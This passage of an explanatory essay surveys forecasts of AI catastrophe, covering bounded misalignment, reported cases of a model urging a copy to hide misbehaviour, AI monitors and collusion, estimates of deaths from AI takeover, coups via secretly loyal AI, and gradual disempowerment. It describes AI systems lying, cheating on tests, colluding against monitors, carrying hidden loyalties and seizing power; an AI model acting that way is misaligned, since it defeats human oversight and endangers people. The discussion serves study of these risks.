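The wording of these outcomes adds more uncertainty. Manifold defines Paperclipalypse as "extinction or similar", which might well include a takeover with a few survivors. AI-Dystopia requires only "great harm" in a civilisation that recognisably continues, and one trader asked where the threshold lay between a more addictive TikTok and a near miss with extinction.

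The number of options may also affect the forecasts. According to a note on another Manifold market, people give an outcome more probability when it is split into several smaller ones. A commenter on the original essay worried that readers who saw five worlds without probabilities would assume 20 percent for each, and all the July figures on Metaculus are within about eight points of that. This may be a coincidence, but it's a reason not to read much into the gap between 24.7 and 16.5 percent.

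### Barak's bad scenarios in 2026

Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, starts from the end. He asks readers to suppose that in the next decade or so the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity at large, and then works out what could have caused it. This comes closer to what Paleka wanted. Barak describes five families of scenarios and says that they overlap:

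- People use AI for a catastrophic cyberattack or to make weapons, such as engineered pathogens.
- Misaligned AI takes power from humans or harms them on a massive scale.
- A few people gain control of the United States or another democracy.
- Authoritarian countries use AI to gain power over democratic ones.
- Many smaller failures combine into what he calls a "hot mess".

Extinction could result from an engineered pathogen, misaligned AI, or a hot mess, so it isn't a separate category. Things could also go "very badly" without an existential catastrophe, for example if a disaster ruined one country and left the rest of the world to recover.

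Barak is fairly relaxed about cyberattacks in the long run. Companies neglect security partly because it takes programmers away from building new features, and that conflict fades as AI makes programming cheaper. Even a small hospital could have AI agents monitoring its network day and night. He is less sure whether defenders will have the advantage against biological weapons. Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous questions, but he thinks this only provides time to build better defences, such as faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. In a 2026 comment, Barak agreed that none of the models then in existence could cause human extinction, whether through misalignment or misuse.

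### Why he doubts an AI conspiracy

Yudkowsky and Soares's book imagines a takeover in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developers and releases a virus, so that desperate humans will give it computing power to find a cure. Barak finds the scenario in *AI 2027* more realistic. In that story, a company uses each AI agent to help build the next, until one of them secretly makes its successor even less loyal to humans. Barak can't rule this out, but he thinks it has become less likely and that there would be warning signs.

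His main reason is a pattern he calls bounded misalignment. Today's models lie, cheat on tests and ignore instructions, but when they fail at a task, the failure is usually related to the task. A model might satisfy the letter of a request but miss its purpose, or it might break rules that any user would expect it to follow, just to finish the task. Barak writes that models generally don't pretend to work on one thing while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. He adds that they are already capable of long plans. When an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages.

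If he is right, AI systems can guard one another. Suppose a monitor misses a certain kind of misbehaviour one time in five. Five monitors whose mistakes were independent would all miss it with a probability of:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

That is about 3 times in 10,000. Adding monitors would achieve nothing if they were colluding with the AI they were watching. The numbers are only an illustration, and the real benefit would be smaller because copies of one model will share some blind spots. Barak suggests giving the monitors different instructions, which should help.

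When Barak posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, a critic who admitted to a bias in favour of *AI 2027* argued that a failure can be closely related to the task and still be hostile. An AI told to maximise profits might take power from its creators because power helps it make money. On this view, an AI turns against people when its goals differ slightly from theirs, it has a real opportunity to gain, and no trained-in rule such as honesty stops it. Current models have few such opportunities. A company can tolerate an employee who sometimes puts his career first, but it would be far more careful before putting him in charge of the whole research department.

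Barak answered in the same discussion, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, that the key question for monitoring is whether models collude. He argued that companies routinely have one copy of a model check another, and that this works because each copy does its assigned job, whereas a professor would be foolish to let one twin supervise the other's exam. Another reader pointed out that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had reported incidents at OpenAI in which a model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Barak said it was a good sign that those incidents had been discovered and that collusion was not widespread.

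The incidents show that collusion can happen, but that monitors sometimes catch it. The critic's point about opportunity is harder to answer, because good behaviour by AI systems with little power is limited evidence of how powerful systems would behave. Barak says his argument would be undermined if models began to show the same long-term goals whatever job they were doing, or if companies replaced many separate agents with a single AI that talks to everyone and knows everything they tell it.

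He thinks even bounded misalignment could do extreme harm once AI systems make high-stakes decisions, including how to build their successors. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink as each generation helps build the next, because staying the same would require an unlikely balance. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and thinks this will take investment and careful work more than new discoveries, but he says it remains to be seen.

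### Concentrated power

Barak writes that he is particularly concerned about concentration of power. He thinks a future controlled by AI or by a small unelected group would not be good, even if everyone were materially well off. Aaronson judges at least one such future differently. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he imagined a single benevolent AI that would provide for everyone and prevent people from harming one another or building a rival that could overthrow it. He thought something would be lost, but given the realistic alternatives he would accept it "in a heartbeat". Aaronson and Barak might therefore disagree about the same future when answering the last question in *Five Worlds*, which is whether the result is good.

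Barak returns to the danger he and Aaronson saw in 2023, that AI systems will carry out orders humans would refuse. His example is a government that sends tax agents after its political opponents. Human agents might leak the story or resign, but AI agents in a data centre would not. Lawmakers did not anticipate what AI can do when they wrote surveillance laws, and he thinks legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

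Barak thinks a defense against power grabs is bound to fail if it relies on training AI to have such good character that it refuses to help. An AI working in a classified setting often can't tell whether its task is part of a larger plot, and he doesn't want AI systems to have the independence to leak secrets whenever they judge it right. He would rather give powerful AI to the courts, legislators, journalists and citizens who watch the government. This keeps decisions with people, but it only works while those groups are still free to act.

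Barak is less worried that AI will create a permanent underclass of people whose work has no value. He argues that as long as democracy survives, voters in that much pain will force the government to respond. A LessWrong commenter objected that governments often ignore policies most voters want, and that a company with advanced AI could tailor its lobbying to every member of Congress. Barak replied that leaders find it much harder to ignore voters when a problem affects their daily lives, as petrol prices do. His answer depends on elections still working, so the economic danger becomes far more serious if democracy fails first.

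### The hot mess

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, no single event will be to blame. He compares this to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict. In one of his examples, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Fewer data centres are built, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only companies and national security agencies have the most powerful AI. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

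In Barak's story, the government's attempt to prevent misuse of AI helps cause the disaster, though no AI needs to seek power and nobody plans a dictatorship. Barak considers many scenarios together because restricting access to AI may reduce the danger from terrorists while increasing the danger from secrecy and concentrated power. He ends the story before saying how many people die. A war between nuclear powers might be a global catastrophe from which humanity recovers, or something worse.

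His guess is about which kind of failure is most likely if things go badly, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. The hot mess also has an advantage over the other categories because he defines it as a catch-all, a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above". Most large disasters have several causes, and many of them would fit. We also can't tell from his first choice how he would compare extinction with a lasting dictatorship, since a hot mess could lead to either.

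Barak calls himself an optimist. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity will avoid the worst mistakes and that the years from 2030 on will be very good, although he worries somewhat about the alternatives. When a LessWrong reader complained that he wouldn't give a date by which his predictions could be tested, he replied that he was not a superforecaster.

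## Why might some people survive an AI catastrophe or takeover?

A war like the one threatened at the end of Barak's hot-mess story could kill billions of people and still leave many alive. The same is true of most disasters that nobody intends to kill everyone. An AI takeover is harder to judge because the AI systems would remain in power and could kill the survivors later. Researchers disagree about whether such systems would have any reason to spare them.

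### How hard it is to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team suspected nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove itself wrong. The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate, leaving aside whether one would try.

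Human extinction would be hard to cause, mainly because people are numerous and adaptable and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of 8 billion people to leave fewer than 8,000. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, since isolated communities would cut themselves off once they knew of the danger. By then, the power stations and data centres that an AI attacker runs on would probably have stopped working because too many of their staff had died.

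The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that a RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The team could not determine how likely engineered disease was to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. It concluded that someone could in principle heat the planet until nobody could live on it, and called this a potential counterexample to its own hypothesis. However, it was unclear what AI would add. The team also warned that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population could die in the next natural disaster.

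Vermeer thinks an AI couldn't cause human extinction by accident. It would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and be able to keep operating without them. He thinks someone might build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. But a war that gets out of hand, or an attack with limited aims, is far more likely to cause a global catastrophe than human extinction.

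RAND's results describe a world humans still run, so they apply less well to an AI that has already taken power. The Existential Risk Observatory made this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It also argued that RAND gave no reason why a superhuman AI should limit itself to three methods. One reader replied that the Observatory should then have described a fourth.

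The Observatory's point about power is stronger. Conquerors usually break their opponents' ability to resist and stop there. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. That makes extinction easier than RAND's analysis suggests. But the takeover itself could kill very few people, and what happened to the survivors would depend on the AI's goals.

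### Three ways a takeover could kill people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took over. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He guesses that a takeover would carry about a 25 percent chance of human extinction and that, in expectation, about half of all living people would die. The second figure is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so he isn't predicting that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity.

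Greenblatt considers three causes of death. First, the AI might kill people during the takeover because killing them would help it take or keep power, and failed attempts by other AI systems could also kill many. Second, once in control, the AI might expand its industry so fast that it boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Third, the AI might actively want people dead.

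A weak AI has more reason to kill during a takeover than a strong one, since people might attack it or build a rival. In the LessWrong discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one reader considered this by far the most plausible path to extinction, arguing that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole could simplify every later step of its plan by removing humanity first. Greenblatt replied that early killing would also provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do better to build up power slowly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the killing comes so late that it makes almost no difference to the AI's chances of success.

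He also pointed out that human coups kill surprisingly few people. Other readers thought the comparison misleading because coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI would not need one. This is a good objection if robots can already do all the necessary work. If they can't, an AI that kills everyone before it can run its whole supply chain risks destroying itself, as AI Impacts, a research group, points out. An AI weak enough to fear people may still need them, so there may be less time than it first appears when an AI would both want to kill everyone and be able to survive doing so.

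Greenblatt thinks an AI could actively want to kill people, though he considers this unlikely. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so the AI might end up with strong and strange preferences about them. It might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. He estimates an 8 percent chance that such motives lead an AI to kill many people and a 4 percent chance that they lead it to kill everyone.

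### The price of sparing people

Industrial expansion is the largest danger in Greenblatt's model. He thinks an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone as a by-product of this expansion. This danger falls outside RAND's three scenarios because it doesn't require a plan to exterminate anyone.

But the AI could avoid this while giving up very little. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then continue. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. The main drawback is the delay, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. If, for illustration, everything an AI could ever reach disappeared at a steady rate over 10 billion years, the AI would lose about one part in 120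 billion of it by waiting a month.

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. Leaving the Earth in good condition would use more than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running the scans as software ("uploading") might take only a trillionth.

Even an AI that cared very little about people might keep them alive. It might do so because of something it picked up in training, or because someone else would reward it, such as an alien civilisation that valued human survival. Greenblatt also takes acausal trade seriously. This is a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. On this theory, humans who kept control of AI in some other part of reality might make it worthwhile for an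 AI here to spare us.

A slight motive to keep people alive would sometimes not be enough to save them. An impatient AI might care about a month's delay far more than the resulting loss of distant galaxies would suggest. Several AI systems might be racing one another, and any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. The AI might also never get round to protecting people. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, though an AI managing a vast industrial expansion might be better at this.

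The same slight motive would do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. If killing a billion people noticeably improved the AI's chance of winning, it would have to care about those people a great deal to spare them.

### How the numbers combine

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85 percent, and the chance that it fails anyway at about 20 percent. He lowers the second figure to 15 percent because some AI systems might care a lot. People would then be safe from industrial expansion with a probability of:

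0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72 percent

He lowers the remaining 28 percent slightly because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. This gives him a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain how he gets from 25 to 15, but 15 percent is also his estimate of the chance that an AI has no motive to spare anyone, and in that case he expects expansion to kill everyone.

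| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone, given a takeover |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent |
| An active wish to kill | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent, if expansion does not cause extinction |

The last figure applies only to the 85 percent of cases in which expansion leaves survivors. Ignoring the small overlap with the 4 percent, the total is:

15 + 4 + (0.85 × 5) ≈ 23 percent

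Greenblatt rounds this to about 25. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects an average of 35 percent of people to die. Expected deaths are therefore:

25 + (0.75 × 35) ≈ 51 percent

By these figures, a takeover is three times as likely to leave survivors as to leave none. But Greenblatt stresses that the survivors would be disempowered, and that the future would probably be much worse than it could have been.

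His 25 percent figure depends on unusual definitions of death and extinction. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes them, without their informed consent, in a way they would consider about as bad as death, or turns them into someone extremely different. If an AI rewired every brain on Earth to approve of it, that would count as extinction even though 8 billion human bodies were still alive. Uploading people against their will also counts as death, unless they would be content with it on reflection. If everyone agreed to be uploaded, that would not count as extinction, even though there might be no living *Homo sapiens* left.

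Greenblatt also counts only extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. If an AI kept people in shelters for 400 years, then lost interest and let them die out, his figure would not include that extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory considers a much longer period. In reply to a reader, its staff point out that an AI in control would have billions of years to do whatever it liked. Someone could therefore accept every step of Greenblatt's model and still think eventual extinction after a takeover was much more likely than 25 percent.

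### Why an indifferent AI would leave no one alive

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that didn't care about people either way would destroy them. Plants and animals contain energy that it could use to speed up its other projects. The sun has far more, but the AI could take both, and if it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

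A reader answered that an AI could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to assign several superhuman guards to watch each person. This weakens Soares's second reason, but an AI that was truly indifferent would have no reason to use even that much.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the view that AI will leave humanity alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light. He compares this to the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was $77 out of about $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

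People might also be unable to get sunlight by trading with AIs. A country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes the weaker partner goes on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and owners sent many of them to slaughter. Soares adds that horses are still around mostly because people like them.

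Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI would be too easygoing to want all the sunlight. Companies want AI that solves hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. A company that built an AI content with one solar panel in the woods would consider the project a failure and build another AI.

Greenblatt would accept most of this. He too expects that an AI with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, and he thinks a lack of ambition would reduce the danger only a little. Yudkowsky accepts that keeping people alive would take few resources. He calculates that every human body could run on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They disagree about whether the AI would be indifferent to people.

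### Would it care a little?

In his comments on Soares's post, Christiano gave several reasons for expecting AI to care somewhat about people. Sparing people would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for or against them would matter more than the resources at stake. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Preferences also seem to form messily. Christiano thinks a mind could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it in many ways, and he knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules them all out.

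In a separate exchange with Soares, he argued from the example of humans, the only advanced minds we have been able to observe. Humans care a little about weaker creatures, even ones that can do nothing for them. Nobody designed them to, and a little kindness does so little harm to survival and reproduction that natural selection would not have acted strongly against it. AI systems learn by imitating humans and are rewarded for being kind, or at least for seeming kind, so they seem more likely to end up kind than humans were. He granted that training could destroy this kindness if it went on long enough in situations where being kind was a serious handicap.

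Christiano thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not to kill billions of people, and he expects the deaths to come mainly from conflict between AI systems. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to AI systems as a group, but it could decide a war between two of them, so neither could risk slowing down to spare the people caught in between. Soares doubts that such wars would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

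In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the argument about care. They write that an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent good. Even if it came to like "free people getting what they want" and devoted a billionth of the universe to that, its other preferences would distort this one. People who love nature would still get rid of its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans might similarly want to alter them.

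They list other ways an AI's slight care could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as examples rather than forecasts, and expect that events would never get even this far.

In several of their examples, however, people survive. The argument shows that an AI that cares slightly about people is unlikely to give them a good future, not that it will leave nobody alive. Greenblatt's definition of death hides some of this difference, because he would count people as dead if an AI had edited them into something very unlike themselves. A world of altered and powerless humans would be a dystopia, but not extinction in the ordinary sense.

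Soares told Christiano that their exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them to suit its preferences. He had already written in a comment on his own post that he was not arguing "with high confidence" against a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had thought little about which of these was more likely, because he cares most about losing the rest of the universe.

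Christiano thinks the target is less narrow than it seems. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you would normally try something else. You don't need a perfect theory of their welfare to notice that they would rather not die. Soares answered that people might approve of each small step an AI offered and still end up in a future they would have rejected at the start. That is a serious worry about people's freedom and future, but it again assumes that they survive.

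### How much depends on this one premise

One reader of Greenblatt's notes agreed with the basic argument but reached a very different result. He put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He gave 1 percent to care that came from training, because he thought getting an AI to value people for their own sake would require alignment work good enough to prevent the takeover. If some concern for humans did survive, he expected an AI to satisfy it with crude simulated people who said "amazing work" all day. He gave another 1 percent to bargains with humans elsewhere in reality and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens.

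These parts add up to between 7 and 12 percent, so his estimate of 10 to 15 percent leaves a little room for error. He doubted the aliens because, besides being kind, they would have to regret losing humans in particular so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it.

Using his figure in Greenblatt's model raises the chance of extinction from expansion from 15 percent to nearly 90, even if the resources needed for shelters, the danger of the takeover and everything else stay the same. If an AI has a 10 to 15 percent chance of caring, it has an 85 to 90 percent chance of not caring, and Greenblatt himself thinks expansion would then kill everyone. Whether someone expects survivors therefore depends on how likely they think an AI is to care even slightly.

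Greenblatt has become less optimistic about it. Later, in the LessWrong discussion, he put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend one part in 10 billion on keeping people alive at 35 percent. He put the chance that trade would give it enough reason at 75 percent, provided that the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

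1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 84 percent

That is close to his original 85 percent. But he agreed with a reader that the two are linked, since a world in which kindness comes naturally would have both kinder AI and kinder aliens. If the two overlapped completely, the chance of a motive would be only 75 percent, or lower if the AI didn't care about trade. He also raised his estimate for something like extinction to about 25 percent. If he meant extinction from expansion alone, as with the earlier 15 percent, adding his other two causes would bring the total to about a third.

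Most of Greenblatt's optimism comes from trade, the part that is hardest to check. Another reader thought that some aliens might pay for free humans, while others might prefer frozen specimens or an unspoiled copy from before the takeover. An AI that wanted to keep all its possible customers could store everyone as data and wait. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered nearly as bad as death.

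People also disagree about what it means for an AI to care a little about humans. Greenblatt assumes the AI would give up a small share of whatever it had. A reader objected that slight preferences don't normally work like that. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI could like having humans around but like having an extra galaxy more.

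Another reader estimated that an AI would give up a very large amount of computing power by keeping even one person in minimal comfort. If the AI turned the matter needed for this into the best possible computer, that computer could do as much work in a second as all of today's computers could in 3 billion years.

Greenblatt agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would spare no one, but he thinks many minds would be different. Most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, however much good they could do with it, because they care about those who already exist rather than treating them as one possible use of some atoms. A third reader called this kind of respect a very narrow target and said that if we could expect AI to have it, the alignment problem would be 90 percent solved. Greenblatt replied that humans have some of this respect, however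 narrow the target, and that ordinary commercial training might give AI a little of it.

### Few deaths or nearly all

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin says the middle of Greenblatt's range, in which an AI kills billions and spares billions, is very unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or near-extinction.

His first reason is that people would fight rather than wait in shelters while the oceans boiled. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that societies tend to hold up under pressure and then fail suddenly, after which deaths can rise very fast. For example, hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

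Levin compares an AI catastrophe to airline accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of crash severity would kill half the passengers and spare the rest. Similarly, a superintelligence might have too little power or ill will to kill many people, or enough to kill humanity many times over.

The plane comparison leaves out the main point of RAND's analysis, which is that humanity lives on every continent, whereas passengers share one cabin and crash together. The comparison works better for an AI that already controls the whole planet than for one still fighting to do so. The argument from resistance also has exceptions. The Dutch surrendered in 1940 because fighting on seemed pointless, and people might surrender to an AI that looked unbeatable for the same reason.

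Levin's last reason is that AI may not base its decisions on how many galaxies it would gain or lose. He writes that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or deliberately malicious persona. A superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. It would then not matter how little an AI would lose by sparing people, and an active wish to kill would account for more of the danger than the 4 percent Greenblatt allows.

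Levin's probabilities are not conditional on a takeover:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Superintelligence kills under 1 percent of people | 63 percent |
| It kills between 1 and 99 percent | 8 percent |
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction kept in zoo-like conditions | 29 percent |

He says this comes to about 89 percent of people dying in expectation if there is a takeover. The sum works if takeover happens only in the last two rows, 37 percent in all, and about half of humanity dies in the middle one:

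(29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37 ≈ 89 percent

This seems to assume that every takeover kills at least 1 percent of people, but a quick surrender could keep deaths below that. If takeovers that killed almost no one made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of deaths would fall to about 70 percent.

His 29 percent includes futures with survivors, so it also can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's figure for extinction. The difference could be large. Killing 99 percent of humanity would leave 80 million people alive, and one commenter on Soares's post guessed that an AI that killed more than 99 percent would go on to kill everyone only two times in three. Levin may be right that there is little middle ground in the number of deaths, but a few thousand people in a zoo would still be permanently disempowered, not extinct.

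### What evidence bears on an AI's motives

The way humans treat other species is mixed evidence about whether an AI would spare people. People protect endangered species at some expense, and they have wiped out others without noticing. Even a perfect record of kindness would be a single example, from creatures that evolved in small groups where being kind often helped them. Christiano thinks one example is worth more than a guess about minds nobody has seen. One of Greenblatt's readers thought the human example was weak evidence about AI unless someone could explain how an AI would become kind too.

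Today's AI systems are a more direct source of evidence, but their politeness is weak evidence that they care about people, because training rewards them for pleasing people. A better test would be whether a model gives up some of what it is working towards to spare a weaker party, when nobody has asked it to and it expects no reward. Researchers could then repeat the test with a thousand times as much at stake for the model. If it still gave up the same share, that would support Greenblatt's idea of slight care. If it stopped, it would look more like the person buying peaches. They could also repeat the test after further training on hard problems, since Christiano accepts that enough pressure could remove the trait. These tests wouldn't show whether aliens would offer an AI something in exchange for our survival, and Greenblatt relies more on such trade than on kindness.

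Barak has found that misbehaviour so far is mostly tied to the AI's task. If that continued, a hostile persona of the kind Levin fears would be less likely. But an AI that wanted only to finish its task might also be indifferent to people, and Greenblatt, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect everyone to die if an indifferent AI takes over.

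## Why might a lasting loss of power be likelier than extinction?

An AI that obeys its users has no reason of its own to kill anyone, but a few users could use it to take power from everyone else. Even if nobody planned that, people might lose their influence once governments and companies no longer needed them. Neither outcome requires an AI that could wipe out humanity, so both may be more likely than extinction. They would count as existential catastrophes only if they lasted, though, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

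### A few people seize power

Aaronson and Barak worried that AI would carry out orders that people would refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a few plotters could use such AI to take over a country, because it could replace soldiers, officials and workers while answering to one person.

In this scenario, AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to misuse it. A head of state could demand that military robots put his commands above the law. The head of an AI company might replace most of his staff with AI, then order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, and armies would eventually use these systems.

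A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself. It could then use them to design weapons without employees who might warn the public, or to hack into robots the army already uses.

In the report's example, the American government puts all advanced AI development under one man, Nathan Reeves, in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears what the Pentagon will do with the technology, so he has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they make. The army buys drones and tanks that run on this AI. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

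Reeves doesn't need to control every soldier or robot in the country to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Afterwards he would have little to fear from strikes, and he could replace his own supporters, whom earlier dictators had to keep happy.

This route needs AI that is better than human experts at several dangerous tasks, a few people who control it, and either an army that relies on it or a way to build a new one. Every safeguard also has to fail. Davidson and his co-authors expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could rush them. They also point to experiments in which researchers trained AI "sleeper agents" that hid their goals until they could act. These make secret loyalties plausible, but Reeves's loyalty has to survive several generations of AI and the army's own tests,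 which is much harder.

The AI also has to be truly loyal to the plotters. In the online discussion of the report, one participant pointed out that plotters can't easily use people to check their AI, since most people would oppose the plan. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power it seized. The attempted coup would then become an AI takeover, with some of the dangers Greenblatt describes. The participants also asked how to classify a ruler who believes he is in charge while AI systems use him for as long as he is useful to them.

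Even an AI perfectly loyal to its owners might not protect most people. Another reader worried about the people its owners don't represent, who would be nearly all of humanity if the owner were a technology executive. He saw a serious risk that people outside the ruling country would not survive in the long run. That would be one of the worst events in history, but it wouldn't be extinction, because the rulers and their population would still be alive.

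### People become unnecessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote, boycott and protest, but mostly because these systems can't run without human work. This second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

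The argument begins with the economy. About 60 percent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, so most production is by people and for people. A company that lets AI take over its work and decisions gains an advantage over rivals that don't, because AI workers never tire and the company can copy a good one for the price of the computing power. People then have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, so employers rely on AI even more. As wages disappear, most people lose their influence over what the economy produces.

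Culture changes in a similar way. An ideology that destroys its believers also destroys its means of spreading, which has always limited the harm ideologies can do. AI systems could create and pass on ideas without human believers, so this limit might no longer hold.

States have treated their citizens better when they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them and to write and interpret the laws.

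Kulveit and colleagues think that the obvious remedy for lost wages, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, could make the political problem worse. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for income, so the state would gain economic power over them just as it stopped needing them. They argue that many remedies have this flaw, because each shifts the burden to another institution that AI is also changing.

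Disempowerment could be mild or extreme. In the milder case, people would be rich, perhaps richer than today, but would decide less and less of what happens. In the more extreme case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people couldn't afford necessities, even in a booming economy.

This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. It requires AI that can do nearly all human work more cheaply than people can, strong competition, and a failure by voters, owners and governments to act in time. The last condition is the easiest to doubt, because if people own all the AI, they also own its profits and could use AI advisers to invest the money and protect their interests.

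In an interview recorded in August 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put this objection to David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth that followed. Kings, too, once held absolute power and became figureheads. He thought owners who produced nothing and understood little of the economy might find that nobody respected their property rights. But he admitted that he couldn't conclusively explain why people wouldn't keep collecting a small income forever.

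The example of the kings also suggests a less gradual process than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and later kings gave up power knowing what had happened to those who resisted. If AI systems had to frighten their owners in the same way, the result would look more like an ordinary AI takeover. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual loss, though many of their families survived and some are still rich.

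### Governments that already hold power

A sitting government can become a dictatorship without a coup, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why this is difficult today. If a government badly mistreats the groups from which it recruits its police and soldiers, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse orders, and as a last resort, the population can revolt.

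AI could weaken all of these checks. Automated forces would attack any group they were ordered to. AI could also monitor what millions of people say and do, so a government might learn of a protest early enough to prevent it. If the government also relied less on its citizens' taxes and work, it would lose little by taking away their freedoms.

Duvenaud thinks even democratic governments would feel pressure to do so. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode released in January 2026, he described a future where many people live on state payments and campaign full-time for their own group to receive more. He thinks protest is tolerable now because most people have to go to work, and that if 30 or 40 percent of the population were free to block roads all day, the state would either restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin saw a tension, because these people would have more time than ever to make trouble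 and AI to help them. Duvenaud agreed and said this would be the reason for the crackdown.

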